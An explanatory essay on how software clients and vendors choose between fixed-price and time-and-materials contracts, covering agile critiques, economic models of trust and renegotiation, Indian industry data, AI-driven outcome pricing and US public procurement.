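Beck and colleagues ranked collaboration above contract negotiation in the 2001 Agile Manifesto, but they didn't explain what a client and vendor should sign. One of the principles behind the Manifesto, reproduced on a signatory's page titled *principled agile*, is to "welcome changing requirements, even late in development". A vendor that has promised a fixed result for a fixed sum can't afford to do this.

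Agile authors also adopted only part of the earlier critique. Scrum Inc., which promotes the agile method Scrum, recommends Parnas and Clements's paper because it explains why developers should inspect and adapt instead of relying on a rigorous initial design. But Parnas and Clements wanted teams to document requirements, modules and interfaces before writing code.

Mary Poppendieck, who had once negotiated supply contracts, wrote two essays on the problem. In Lean Essays' *Righteous Contracts* (2002), she argued that competitive bidding for a fixed price tends to select the vendor that understands the job least. Suppose the clinic's system will take 1,200 hours, and three equally efficient vendors estimate 900, 1,200 and 1,500. At $100 an hour, the first wins with a bid of $90,000, and the clinic thinks it has chosen the most efficient firm. The work then costs the vendor $96,000, so it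 loses $6,000 unless it can find something to charge extra for.

A vendor that is losing money on a fixed-price contract will look for gaps in the specification. Harde compares this to selling somebody a house and charging extra for the bricks. If the specification requires only that the system be fast, the vendor delivers a slow one and offers to speed it up for a fee. The client expects this and resists every change, including those its users need.

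Poppendieck didn't recommend time and materials either, because the client then pays for people to check hours and approve tasks, which doesn't improve the software. She advised vendors never to let a client fix the cost, the schedule and the features at once. Instead, she said, the two sides should agree on a business goal and a target cost, build in short cycles, and let the list of features change. If they can't meet the target, they should share the burden.

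Her evidence came from car manufacturing. Clark and Fujimoto had found in a 1991 study that Japanese carmakers let outside toolmakers start cutting the dies for body panels while the design was still changing. Late changes in Japan cost 10 to 20 percent of a die's original price, against 30 to 50 percent in the United States, where firms waited for a finished design and toolmakers treated changes as a source of profit. The parallel with software is suggestive, but carmakers order dies from the same firms repeatedly. The clinic may buy one booking system in ten years, so a vendor has much less to lose by disappointing it.

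Kent Beck, who co-wrote the Manifesto, and Dave Cleal had proposed a similar contract, the optional scope contract. It fixes the price, the time and the quality, and leaves the features open. The clinic might agree to pay $100,000 for five months' work by a named team, which comes to 1,000 hours at $100 an hour. Every feature has to pass agreed tests before it counts as finished. The list of features is only a plan, and the clinic can reorder it at any time.

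In the first month, the old records system turns out to need 200 more hours than the vendor expected. In the second, the doctors ask for the question about the reason for the visit. The clinic makes room by giving up the reminders and the choice of doctor:

| Feature | Planned hours | Actual hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| See free slots and book one | 300 | 500 |
| Cancel or move an appointment | 120 | 120 |
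| Close the diary of a doctor who is ill | 100 | 100 |
| Book for somebody else | 130 | 130 |
| Book a nurse | 100 | 100 |
| Text reminders | 150 | dropped |
| Choose a doctor | 100 | dropped |
| Give a reason for the visit | not planned | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

The vendor's costs are $80,000, so it earns the $20,000 it expected. Building everything, including the new question, would have taken 1,250 hours. Under time and materials, the clinic would have paid $125,000 for the complete system. Under a fixed price of $100,000 plus a $5,000 change request for the question, the clinic would have paid $105,000, and the vendor would have earned only $5,000.

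On these figures, the fixed price is the best deal for the clinic, provided that the vendor absorbs the loss without lowering quality. This also depends on the vendor having underestimated the job, since a vendor that had foreseen all the work would have quoted $125,000 from the start. With optional scope, the clinic still bears the overrun, but it gets fewer features instead of a larger bill. In return, it can swap one feature for another without reopening the contract, and a vendor that runs short of time can leave out a feature instead of skimping on tests.

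Open scope can also excuse poor planning. The vendor estimated 300 hours for a feature that took 500, and it lost no money on the mistake. As under time and materials, the clinic can't easily tell whether the task was hard or the team was slow. The clinic could protect itself by making a few features compulsory, such as booking and cancelling. But the vendor would then want to know exactly what "cancelling" includes, and the two sides would again have to write a specification and price the risk for those features.

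A client also can't postpone every decision just because the features are open. Boehm found development in small steps hard to distinguish from the oldest method, writing some code and then fixing it. Working in small steps also assumes that the system will stay easy to change, which isn't always true. In one case he described, users welcomed a clearer set of equipment codes but couldn't adopt it, because a committee had just made the old codes the company standard. The clinic could have the same problem if its first version stored one telephone number per patient. By the time somebody realized that parents and teenagers might need separate numbers, the staff might have built their vaccination lists around that single number.

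Neither optional scope nor any other new form became the standard agile contract. *Contracting in Agile Software Projects* (Zijdemans, 2013), a Leiden University thesis, reported that no widely known type of contract yet suited agile work perfectly. Agile teams were still using types of contract that predated Scrum.

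## The case that contracts follow trust and the cost of renegotiation

Economists who study contracts agree with the agile critics that clients will want changes after signing, but they think a client may still have good reasons to fix the price of a system it knows it hasn't fully specified. They consider how much the changes will cost under each kind of contract and how far the client trusts the vendor.

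### Wasted hours or costly changes

In 2001, the economists Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis compared fixed-price contracts with cost-plus contracts, under which the client reimburses the vendor's costs and pays a fee on top. Time and materials works in much the same way, because the client pays for every extra hour. Shi and Susarla (2009), in *Choosing Procurement Contracts To Facilitate Self-Enforcement*, summarise the result as a trade-off in which a fixed price cuts waste but makes changes expensive, while cost-plus makes changes cheaper but allows more waste.

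Part of the extra expense is technical, because a vendor working under a fixed price has probably settled the system's framework early, which makes it harder to change. The rest is the renegotiation cost, which is what the parties lose in delay, dispute and higher prices when they change a signed contract. Bajari and Tadelis attribute this cost to the two sides' unequal information. Shi and Susarla focus on what a vendor may do to strengthen its bargaining position.

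Suppose the clinic wants to add bookable hours for its nurses, and the vendor can do the work for $4,000. Another firm would need $10,000, because it would first have to learn how the code works. In Shi and Susarla's model, the two sides split the difference, so the clinic pays $7,000. But if the vendor has left its code so obscure that an outsider would need $14,000, the price rises to $9,000, and the vendor earns another $2,000 for making the system worse. It can also raise the price by using tools that no other firm knows, or by being slow to explain the system to a possible successor. Shi and Susarla add that a vendor may keep quiet about a problem before signing, so that the client has to order a change later.

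The same model gives a reason why fixed-price specifications are so detailed. Let *τ* be the share of possible situations that the contract covers, and *T* the complexity of the project. Writing the contract costs *τ²T*/2, so the marginal cost of coverage is *τT*. The parties should stop writing when this equals *m*, the expected cost of dealing with a situation they left out, which gives *τ* = *m*/*T*.

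If *m* is 30 and *T* is 40, the specification should cover 75 percent of the situations. If the project is twice as complex, it should cover only 37.5 percent. If haggling under a fixed price raises *m* from 30 to 36, the best coverage for the simpler project rises from 75 to 90 percent. A long specification may therefore reflect the client's dread of renegotiation rather than a belief that the document is complete.

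### An invented example with five changes

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the original job costs 100 if the vendor works efficiently. For a fixed price, the vendor adds 10 to cover its risk. Each change costs 5 for the work and another 3 to renegotiate the contract. Under time and materials, the client avoids paying for the vendor's risk and for renegotiation, but the vendor's wasted time adds 20 percent to the cost of all work, including the changes.

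With *n* changes, the fixed-price project costs 100 + 10 + (5 + 3)*n*, or 110 + 8*n*. The time-and-materials project costs 1.2 × (100 + 5*n*), or 120 + 6*n*.

| Number of changes | Fixed price | Time and materials |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 110 | 120 |
| 2 | 126 | 132 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 |
| 8 | 174 | 168 |
| 10 | 190 | 180 |

The two contracts cost the same if there are five changes. A client that expects only three should still fix the price, even though it knows the specification is wrong. Discovering requirements during the work justifies hourly payment only if the changes are numerous or expensive enough to outweigh the waste.

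The break-even point depends heavily on how much waste the client expects. At 30 percent waste, the time-and-materials project costs 130 + 6.5*n*, and the fixed price is cheaper for up to 13 changes. At 10 percent, it costs 110 + 5.5*n*, and time and materials is cheaper from the first change. The clinic can estimate the number of changes from its own plans, but it has to know something about the vendor to estimate the waste.

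### Who caused the overrun?

Suppose the clinic's booking system was expected to take 1,000 hours and took 1,500. The vendor blames the doctors, who kept changing their minds, and the old records system, which was worse than anyone had admitted. The clinic blames slow programmers. Each has emails to support its version, and a judge would have to reconstruct months of conversations to decide how many of the extra 500 hours were each side's fault.

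Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, studied how clients and vendors in the Indian software industry dealt with the risk of overruns. Olken (2008) explained their reasoning in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*. Nobody knows how difficult a custom system will be until the work starts, and some vendors are more prone to overruns than others. A contract gives little protection, because each side can blame the other for the delay.

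The client could punish a bad vendor by never hiring it again, or it could fix the price so that the vendor pays for any overrun. Under a fixed price, the vendor also pays for overruns it didn't cause, so the client is tempted to demand more than it ordered or to answer questions slowly. Vendors therefore prefer time and materials, but clients reserve it for vendors with a good reputation because others might waste their money.

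This works only if a vendor has something to lose by cheating. Olken shows how much it must stand to lose, using a simplified version of a 1996 model by the French economist Jean Tirole. A vendor receives a price *p* for each job. Good work costs it *G*, bad work costs it nothing, and a client that receives bad work never pays it again. After each job there is a chance *λ* that the relationship ends anyway. If the vendor always does good work, it can expect to earn (*p* − *G*)/*λ* in total. If it cheats, it earns *p* once. It therefore stays honest as long as (*p* − *G*)/*λ* is at least *p*.

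With a price of $100,000 and costs of $80,000, *λ* can't be more than 20 percent, so the vendor must expect at least five jobs on average. A bank that orders software every few months can offer that much future business. The clinic may buy one booking system in ten years, so it has to hope that other clients would hear about bad work and stop hiring the vendor too.

Olken also considers clients who can't tell honest suppliers from dishonest ones. These clients can pay a newcomer nothing for its first job. A dishonest supplier has no reason to accept, because it will lose the client before it earns any money, while an honest one accepts the loss and recovers it through later prices. A new vendor wouldn't build a clinic's booking system for free, but it makes a similar investment when it accepts a fixed price and absorbs an overrun. The model can also explain why a client with a good supplier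 may turn down a newcomer's low price, which doesn't compensate the client for the risk of bad work.

### What Banerjee and Duflo found in India

Banerjee and Duflo's data covered 230 projects by 125 software firms. Duflo (1999) says in her MIT doctoral thesis, *Essays in empirical development economics*, that she collected the data herself. The information came from each firm's chief executive, another senior person or a project manager, according to the record Banerjee and Duflo deposited with the data.

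India was a good place to look for the effects of reputation because lawsuits there were slow. Olken reproduced a 2008 ranking from the World Bank's Doing Business project that placed India among the ten hardest of 178 countries for enforcing a contract. Enforcement took an average of 1,047 days in South Asia. A vendor and client who expect to wait nearly three years for a judgment have good reason to rely on something other than the courts. Reputation might therefore matter less where courts are quick, although even a quick court would struggle to decide who caused the clinic's extra 500 hours.

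Nobody can measure reputation directly, so the researchers used four facts about the vendor or the job that should go with it:

- the age of the firm, because vendors that cheat lose repeat business and eventually close;
- whether the vendor had worked for the client before;
- whether it had an ISO quality certificate, which an outside body awards to firms that follow documented procedures;
- whether the job was internal, meaning that the vendor was working for its own parent company.

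They ranked the contracts from fixed price, through mixed contracts, to time and materials, and estimated how each of the four moved a contract along this scale, allowing for differences between projects, clients and firms. They ran similar estimates for the size of each overrun and the share of it the vendor paid.

In the results that Olken reproduces, young vendors were less likely than older ones to get time-and-materials contracts, and vendors on internal projects were more likely to get them. Neither previous work for the client nor ISO certification made a clear difference to the type of contract. These results give the theory mixed support, since repeated business should be the most direct source of trust.

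Reputation mattered more consistently for who paid when a project overran. Young vendors paid a larger share of the overrun, while vendors that had worked for the client before, held an ISO certificate or were working for a parent company paid a smaller share. But the estimates were imprecise, and some lost statistical significance when the researchers changed the method.

The difference between these two sets of results matters for anyone who counts contract types, because the type may not show who ends up paying for an overrun. A client and vendor who know each other may sign a fixed-price contract out of habit, or because the client's accountants insist on it, and then share an overrun that the contract assigns to the vendor. Under the contract, the clinic's vendor would lose $20,000 on a 1,500-hour job. If the clinic admits that its doctors caused half the delay and wants the same firm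 next year, it may offer to pay part of the overrun. Banerjee and Duflo emphasise that both the original contract and the renegotiated outcome varied with reputation.

### Reputation, skill or bargaining power

Older firms may be more skilled. If they waste less time, a client risks less by paying them by the hour, even if it doesn't think they are more honest. Skill should also lead to smaller overruns, but Olken's tables show no statistically significant link between the size of overruns and the vendor's age, certification or history with the client. This is some evidence against skill as the explanation, but it is not decisive, because experienced vendors may get harder projects. Their overruns could then be as large as everyone else's even if they work better.

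The ISO certificate has the same ambiguity. Arora and Asundi (1999), in *Quality Certification and the Economics of Contract Software Development*, studied Indian vendors and concluded that certification helped them grow. They also found partial support for the idea that certified firms earned more revenue for their size, which would be consistent with better work. Most firms regarded the certificate as a marketing ploy, but some went on to introduce more systematic methods. A client can't tell from the certificate which kind of firm it is dealing with. Documented procedures also don't prove that a vendor will bill honestly.

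An established vendor may also be able to refuse a fixed price. If it has more work than it can handle, it can tell the client to pay by the hour or go elsewhere, while a two-year-old firm has to accept the terms it is offered. This would produce the same pattern in the contracts without any trust. It might also explain why old vendors paid a smaller share of overruns. Bargaining power explains the internal projects less well, because a subsidiary can hardly threaten to leave its parent. But a parent company has little reason to make its subsidiary bear a loss, since the loss ends up in the parent's own accounts.

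Young vendors in this study had less protection from overruns than old ones, which is evidence against one rival explanation. Economists often assume that whoever can best afford a loss should bear the risk. Young vendors are usually small, and their clients in the study were large corporations, so by that reasoning young vendors should have had more protection. Clients seem to have cared more about controlling unfamiliar vendors than about who could afford an overrun.

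This evidence comes from comparing different firms in the 1990s, not from following individual vendors as they aged. A firm founded in 1985 may have differed from one founded in 1995 from its first day, in which case its contracts would be a poor guide to what the younger firm could expect ten years later. Banerjee and Duflo completed their first draft in November 1998, when the industry was young and many foreign clients had little experience of it. The evidence also lacks the clients' accounts, and a vendor explaining an overrun to a researcher has an obvious reason to blame the client.

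### A small Indian follow-up

Rathinam (2004), in *Determinants of Inter-Firm Contractual Relations*, looked for the same pattern in 48 contracts held by firms at Technopark, a technology park in the southern Indian city of Thiruvananthapuram. He theorized that clients use different signs of reputation to judge a vendor's competence and honesty. Before agreeing to time and materials, he expected, they would require a certificate to show that the vendor was competent and a long history, either in business or with the client, to show that it was honest.

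He concluded that the evidence supported his theory, and that firms relied on certificates and repeated dealings more than on the courts. But the sample is weak evidence about custom software. Medical and business transcription made up around 30 percent of the contracts, and the rest included legal transcription, networking and web design. Most of the firms were young, and only a third had a quality certificate.

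Rathinam's results also make Banerjee and Duflo's harder to interpret. He found that vendors with good reputations tended to get the most complicated and uncertain projects, and that these projects tended to be on time and materials. Suppose a hospital hires an old firm to build a difficult records system and a new firm to build a simple website. It pays the old firm by the hour because nobody can estimate the work, and pays the new firm a fixed price. A researcher would find that the older firm got the hourly contract, even if the hospital trusted both equally. Banerjee and Duflo allowed for differences between projects, but a survey can't record everything that makes software hard to estimate.

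The Technopark contracts give some idea of how much work negotiation takes. They averaged just under six pages, and preparing the proposal, specification and contract took an average of 12 percent of the hours. That is a large share for small jobs, and the most common size was only 400 hours. More than half the projects later needed their hours or cost revised, but the average revision was about 5 percent of spending, and no firm reported a dispute. Renegotiation seems to have been fairly easy for these firms, though vendors might hesitate to tell a visiting researcher about disputes with clients.

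### Trusting a vendor to do what?

Banerjee and Duflo treated a vendor's reputation as a reason to pay by the hour. Shi and Susarla argue that it can also be a reason to fix the price, depending on what the vendor is known for. A client paying for time and materials worries that the vendor will waste hours, so it looks for one with a record of keeping costs down. If the price is fixed, the client worries about being overcharged for changes and looks for a vendor that bargains fairly.

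In the invented example, if the clinic trusts its vendor to be efficient and expects 10 percent waste instead of 20, time and materials costs 110 + 5.5*n* and is cheaper than the original fixed-price project whenever there is a change. If the clinic trusts the vendor to price changes fairly, the renegotiation cost disappears and the fixed-price project costs 110 + 5*n*, which is cheaper than time and materials with 20 percent waste however many changes the clinic orders. If the clinic trusted the vendor on both counts, the choice would matter much less.

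Shi and Susarla's model also includes clients' promises. Under time and materials, the client may promise a bonus if the vendor keeps costs low, but a court couldn't judge whether low costs were due to hard work or an easy job. Once the client has the savings, it has a reason not to pay. Under a fixed price, the vendor promises reasonable prices for changes and can gain by breaking that promise. If either side breaks its promise, they go back to dealing as strangers. When both care enough about future business, they can get the best possible result under either contract, but when they care only moderately, they should choose the one that gives them less to gain by cheating.

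To test this, Shi and Susarla used information technology contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The median contract lasted four years, and the filings showed the prices, past dealings between the two firms and the chance of future ones. Vendors known for fair bargaining were more likely to get fixed prices, and those known for cutting costs were more likely to get cost-plus contracts. Fixed prices were also more common where the cost of having another firm make the changes varied little, because the vendor then has less to gain from making its code obscure.

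Complexity affected the choice between fixed-price and time-and-materials contracts only when the parties had no continuing relationship. Fixed-price contracts were also less detailed between parties who expected to keep working together than between strangers. Both findings fit the model well, because a clinic that expects its vendor to charge fairly for the nurses' hours doesn't need to spend February trying to predict them.

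These were large, long-term contracts, and many covered running systems as well as writing software. Public companies file such contracts because they matter to investors, so small jobs like the clinic's are unlikely to appear. The researchers found that cost-plus was more common when the client had dealt with the vendor before, as had earlier studies of drilling and computer services. Banerjee and Duflo, however, found that past dealings had no clear effect on contract type.

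### When the client can watch the work

A website for small programming jobs offers a different test, because clients there could see far more than the clinic can. Lin, Viswanathan and Agarwal (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Online Software Outsourcing*, obtained the site's records of bids, ratings and private messages. The site had more than 250,000 developers and 120,000 buyers worldwide, and most projects cost between $150 and $300.

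Until September 2009, every job had a fixed price. The buyer described the work, developers submitted sealed bids, and the buyer chose one, not necessarily the cheapest. The buyer then paid the money into an account held by the website, which released it once the buyer had tested and accepted the program. Buyers and developers publicly rated each other from 1 to 10.

The website then began to allow payment by the hour, but only with monitoring software. While a developer worked, the software took screenshots, webcam pictures and random samples of keystrokes. A buyer who suspected padded hours could use these records in arbitration, and could end the contract at any time.

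Lin and colleagues found that a developer's ratings helped it win fixed-price jobs but made no significant difference to its chances of winning hourly ones. Banerjee and Duflo's reasoning implies the opposite, that a good reputation should matter most for hourly work, where an unknown vendor can waste the client's money. Lin and colleagues had expected ratings to matter less for hourly work because buyers can monitor it. A buyer who can watch a developer work and dismiss them after two hours risks little by trying someone cheap and unrated. At a fixed price, the buyer might not learn until the deadline that the developer was incompetent.

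This contradicts the simple prediction but fits the economics behind it. Reputation is valuable when the client faces a risk it can't see or stop. In India, hourly payment exposed the client to months of hidden waste. On the website, the monitoring software removed most of that risk, and a failed fixed-price job became the greater one.

Certificates didn't help in either case, which isn't very surprising, since developers could retake the online exams until they passed. This is weak evidence about ISO certificates, which require a firm to change its procedures or at least document them.

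Lin and colleagues call the new option a natural experiment because the website introduced it for everyone at once, but each buyer then chose whether to use it. Those who chose hourly work may have been more confident about judging programmers, and so less interested in ratings, whether or not they ever looked at a screenshot. Lin and colleagues also studied who wins a job once the buyer has chosen the contract, whereas Banerjee and Duflo studied which contract the buyer chooses. A buyer can check a $200 script in an evening, but the clinic's manager couldn't tell from thousands of screenshots whether the programmer was building a good database.

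### Two contracts for the same software

Trust can explain why two software projects with equally vague requirements have different kinds of contract. A clinic might insist on a fixed price from a firm it found online last week, yet happily pay by the hour for the same work from the firm that has maintained its website for eight years. The agile critique doesn't account for this difference. It holds that nobody should sign a fixed price for software that nobody can specify in advance, which implies that equally uncertain projects should have the same kind of contract.

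It also explains why a client that accepts everything Brooks wrote about specifications may still want a fixed price. With an unfamiliar vendor, the clinic risks paying for changes it can't foresee under a fixed price, or for waste it can't detect under time-and-materials. It may prefer to pay for changes, because it sees each one before agreeing to pay. Beck and colleagues' preference for collaboration over contract negotiation is good advice for partners who expect to work together again, but it gives the clinic no way to find out whether a new vendor will collaborate.

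Hourly payment could therefore spread without anyone changing their mind about specifications. As vendors get older and clients return to the same ones, more clients will trust their vendors enough to accept time and materials. The trend can also reverse, because a fast-growing industry attracts inexperienced vendors and first-time buyers. Banerjee and Duflo surveyed the Indian firms only once, so their data can't show which way contracts moved as the firms matured.

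Agile methods may reduce how much a client needs to trust a vendor. The clinic can't usefully monitor keystrokes, but it can try out a new booking page every two weeks and stop paying if the page doesn't work. After three bad sprints, it has lost six weeks' fees rather than the whole $100,000. If clients reason this way, they accepted hourly payment partly because short cycles let them check an unfamiliar vendor early, and not only because the requirements kept changing.

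## Did the industry really move away from fixed prices?

Published figures offer little evidence that the software industry moved from fixed prices to hourly payment, although most explanations of the shift depend on that assumption. Fixed price is the most common contract in every sample that researchers have tabulated, and its share of revenue in the Indian software industry has risen.

### Contract shares in the published studies

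Fink and Lichtenstein collected the share of each contract type from earlier research on outsourced software. They used Banerjee and Duflo's survey and studies by Gopal, Lichtenstein, Ethiraj, Gefen, Dey, Tiwana, Ramachandran and their colleagues. The last row below is for the European bank whose contracts they analysed themselves.

| Study | Projects | Fixed price | Time and materials | Mixed or other |
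|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Banerjee and Duflo (2000) | 230 | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| Gopal and colleagues (2003) | 93 | 59% | 41% | – |
| Lichtenstein (2004) | 17 | 100% | – | – |
| Ethiraj and colleagues (2005) | 138 | 61% | 39% | – |
| Gefen and colleagues (2008) | 270 | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| Dey and colleagues (2010) | 15 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Tiwana (2010) | 120 | 74% | 26% | – |
| Ramachandran and Gopal (2010) | 85 | 61% | 39% | – |
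| Gopal and Koka (2010, 2012) | 105 | about 60% | about 40% | – |
| Fink and Lichtenstein (2014) | 237 | 76% | 24% | – |

The highest and lowest fixed-price shares in the table come from the two smallest samples. All 17 of Lichtenstein's contracts had fixed prices, as did six of Dey's 15 (40 percent). The other shares are between 58 and 76 percent.

The table has fewer independent samples than rows. Lichtenstein also co-wrote Gefen's study of 270 contracts, of which 67 percent (about 180) were fixed-price and 21 percent (about 57) were time-and-materials. The 2014 sample has exactly 180 and 57 of these contracts. They add up to 237, which is also the number left in Gefen's study without its 33 mixed contracts. The two rows almost certainly cover the same contracts, with the mixed ones included in only one row. Gopal worked on three of the other samples. The 93 projects in one of them all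 came from a single Indian vendor, and Gopal's papers with Koka use parts of one dataset. Much of the table may therefore reflect the habits of a few companies.

The increase in the table from 58 percent fixed-price in 2000 to 76 percent in 2014 isn't evidence that fixed prices became more common. Those are the years of publication, and the bank signed its contracts between January 2000 and April 2003, only a few years after Duflo collected her data. The first row also describes Indian vendors, while the last describes a European client.

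The studies also count contracts, not money. Suppose the clinic signs three fixed-price contracts for $50,000 each and one hourly contract for $450,000. Three quarters of its contracts have a fixed price, but they account for only a quarter of its spending. The difference matters because larger projects are more often on time and materials, at least in the Indian vendor's data. The counts can also leave out later work. Lichtenstein found that clients paid for major maintenance on the systems in his all-fixed-price sample by time and materials.

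None of these samples goes back to the 1970s or 1980s, when critics were attacking the practice of specifying software before building it. The large US companies that INPUT interviewed in 1994 preferred fixed prices, but that doesn't show how many of their contracts were fixed-price. Clients may have moved towards hourly payment before anyone started counting contracts, or they may always have used both hourly and fixed-price contracts.

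### Twenty years of Indian figures

Indian vendors report how much of their revenue comes from fixed-price work, which allows a comparison over time. Their fiscal years end in March.

| Whose revenue | Period | Share from fixed prices |
|---|---|---:|
| Infosys | Fiscal 2004 | 33.7% |
| Infosys | Fiscal 2005 | 30.0% |
| Wipro | April to June 2007 | 24.6% |
| Wipro | July to September 2008 | 31.6% |
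| Indian industry | Fiscal 2009 | 38% |
| Indian industry | Early 2015 | 48% |
| Infosys | Fiscal 2025 | 54% |
| Infosys | Fiscal 2026 | 54% |

The industry figures come from Nasscom, the Indian trade body, as reported by the Hindu Business Line (2015). The share of time and materials fell from 62 to 52 percent over the same years. The rise at Wipro, reported by Business Standard, came partly during the financial crisis. According to the Deccan Herald, Nasscom's president mentioned an increase in fixed-price contracts when he described how the industry had coped with a difficult year. A client whose sales are falling has good reason to want a predictable bill.

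Banerjee and Duflo's reasoning implies that the share of fixed-price contracts should have fallen as Indian vendors grew older and earned their clients' trust. It rose instead, which Ganesh Natarajan, who ran the Indian vendor Zensar, saw as a sign of maturity. That is plausible, because a vendor that has built twenty booking systems can estimate the cost of the next one and risks less by agreeing to a fixed price.

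An experienced vendor can also earn more at a fixed price, because it keeps what it saves by reusing code. Under hourly payment, finishing the clinic's job in 700 hours instead of 1,000 would cut the vendor's profit from $20,000 to $14,000. An analyst quoted in Business Standard's *Indian IT looks at fixed price deals to squeeze higher margins* said vendors were moving towards fixed prices in 2017 because that was where they would benefit from automation.

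However, the series covers more than custom software. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told the Hindu Business Line that many fixed-price contracts were really managed services, in which the vendor runs something for the client at an agreed fee. Infosys's accounts cover consulting, cloud services, maintenance and business processing as well as development, and the company classes maintenance for a set fee as fixed-price work. Its figures for 2004 and 2005 counted fixed-price, fixed-timeframe projects as a share of services revenue, so part of the later rise may come from a broader definition. The other 46 percent is not all billed by the hour, since Infosys also charges by the unit of work.

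The increase may therefore have come more from clients outsourcing the running of their systems than from new confidence in specifications. Natarajan expected 70 to 75 percent of the industry's revenue to come from fixed prices within two or three years, but Infosys was still at 54 percent eleven years later. Even so, a large move towards hourly payment should have shown up in these figures, and the fixed-price share rose instead.

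### AI and the price of software services

AI has given clients a new reason to object to paying by the hour. Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh (2026), in *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts*, report that the large vendors increasingly tie their fees to outcomes. The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized vendor, told them that clients wanted the same work for 25 to 30 percent less.

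Under outcome-based pricing, unlike both older arrangements, the client pays for use or for a result in its business. The clinic might pay $2 for every appointment that patients book online, and it would not need to list the features. The vendor would earn nothing from a page that matched its specification but drove patients back to the telephone. A vendor has much more control over how well it builds a page than over how many people use it. To collect $100,000, it would need 50,000 bookings, and it would depend on the receptionist to tell callers about the page.

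This may be why outcome pricing has gone furthest in routine office work, where results are easier to count. At Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest vendor, about 80 percent of contracts for finance, human resources and similar services now depend on outcome measures. An unnamed source told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that this was double the share in late 2023. At Cognizant, the share is 45 percent for contracts to run clients' business processes, according to Malik (2026) in *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI*, and neither company's figure covers custom software.

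Malik found only a small increase across all their work. Outcome-based contracts remained a small part of revenue and best suited short, AI-led jobs. Infosys had seen more interest from clients but no significant rise in deals. Vendors also have a motive to talk up the change, because investors have been giving lower valuations to companies that bill by the hour. In MarketBeat's *Wipro Q4 25/26 (Media) Earnings Call Transcript*, Wipro's chief executive said many client contracts were becoming modular and tied to milestones, which is closer to fixed prices for small pieces of work.

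"Value-based" pricing predates the current AI boom. In 1994 INPUT asked clients to rate it against fixed prices and hourly payment, and a fifth of the clients used bonus payments.

AI has also changed what clients renegotiate. Economists had worried about clients wanting something new after signing, but now a client may want the same work at a lower price because the work has become cheaper. Under a fixed price, the vendor keeps those savings unless the contract is renegotiated. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that companies are revisiting contracts before they are due for renewal.

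Some vendors promise the savings in advance. Tech Mahindra's chief executive complained that rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years and guaranteeing prices on that basis. If the gains fall short, those vendors will bear the overrun, as in any fixed-price contract. Other vendors share the savings with the client. People familiar with Cognizant's deal with Daimler Truck said the two companies would split the savings from AI. The broker Systematix expects prices for traditional services to face more pressure before new AI work makes up for it, according to Webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026).

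The evidence since the late 1990s doesn't show a general move from fixed prices to time and materials. In India, a growing share of revenue came from fixed-price contracts, and the newest contracts are again moving away from hourly billing, though not back towards long specifications.

### The spread of agile methods

Evidence of a change in how programmers organise their work is much easier to find. When the research firm Forrester asked about 1,300 IT professionals in 2009 which method came closest to their own, about 35 percent chose an agile one and 13 percent chose waterfall. In a 2018 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 85 percent of the professional developers who answered the question had experience of agile work. The same year, 97 percent of respondents to the *State of Agile* survey said their organisation used agile methods.

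These three numbers are not comparable enough to show a trend. Forrester made people choose one method, while Stack Overflow let them tick several and asked about experience, so a programmer who had spent one year in an agile team and ten in a waterfall one could tick both. The 97 percent comes from a survey by CollabNet VersionOne, which sold software for managing agile projects, and the respondents were likely to be interested in the subject. That survey also counted an organisation as agile even if only some of its teams were.

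People also use the word "agile" loosely. A team that meets every morning but works through a specification approved months earlier may call itself agile, but it doesn't meet the definition that matters for contracts, because nobody revises the requirements between cycles. The surveys don't show how many teams work this way. Their exact percentages are unreliable, but they are still good evidence that short cycles became common and that few programmers now describe their work as waterfall.

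The Indian figures suggest that the spread of agile work didn't make fixed-price contracts less common, as it should have if agile work required hourly payment. Vendors and clients could combine the two, for example by fixing a price per sprint or per feature. Even an ordinary fixed-price contract can provide for early deliveries. At the bank Fink and Lichtenstein studied, contracts could include meetings, approvals and milestones at which the vendor handed over part of the software without being paid. Such milestones give the client a chance to see working software before the end, though they don't make a project agile.

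This makes the label on a contract a poor guide to how much the client specified beforehand. Suppose the clinic buys fifteen sprints, each at a set price, and decides before each one what the team should build. A researcher would record one or fifteen fixed-price contracts, although the clinic worked out its requirements along the way. The share of fixed-price contracts could therefore stay stable even if many clients stopped specifying everything in advance. The samples above can't show how many did, because they record only the form of payment.

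### Public buyers

Governments have both discouraged and encouraged time-and-materials contracts. US federal rules make them a last resort. An official must state in writing that no other type of contract is suitable, and the contract must set a ceiling price that the vendor exceeds at its own risk. Yet 18F, the government's software consultancy, recommended time and materials for agile work.

An agency can follow both by signing a capped time-and-materials contract, which pays the vendor by time up to an agreed ceiling. If the clinic were a federal agency, it might agree to $100 an hour up to $150,000. After 1,500 hours the vendor could stop, even if patients still couldn't cancel an appointment. Under a fixed price, the vendor would have to finish. The ceiling protects the agency's budget but doesn't guarantee a working system, so the agency needs to see usable software well before the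 money runs out.

The General Services Administration closed 18F in March 2025, so no government office now promotes the guide or helps agencies apply it. In April, a presidential order began a rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation, and agencies started using simplified text before the formal rulemaking.

Officials who choose a fixed price don't have to explain why hourly payment would be worse. Two agencies with equally vague requirements may therefore choose differently because only one has a contracting officer willing to write the justification for hourly payment. This makes government contracts weak evidence of what buyers would choose under neutral rules. A rise in fixed-price sprints, for instance, could mean that agencies like the arrangement or that it is the easiest way to do agile work without asking for an exception.

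### Software that a firm writes for itself

These contract figures exclude a large part of custom software because the client's own employees write it. The employer pays them for their time and bears the cost if the work takes longer than expected, so it has no fixed price to move away from. It can also switch from waterfall to sprints without renegotiating a vendor's contract, which removes one of the main obstacles to revising requirements halfway through. Agile methods could therefore have spread through in-house departments without any change to outside contracts.

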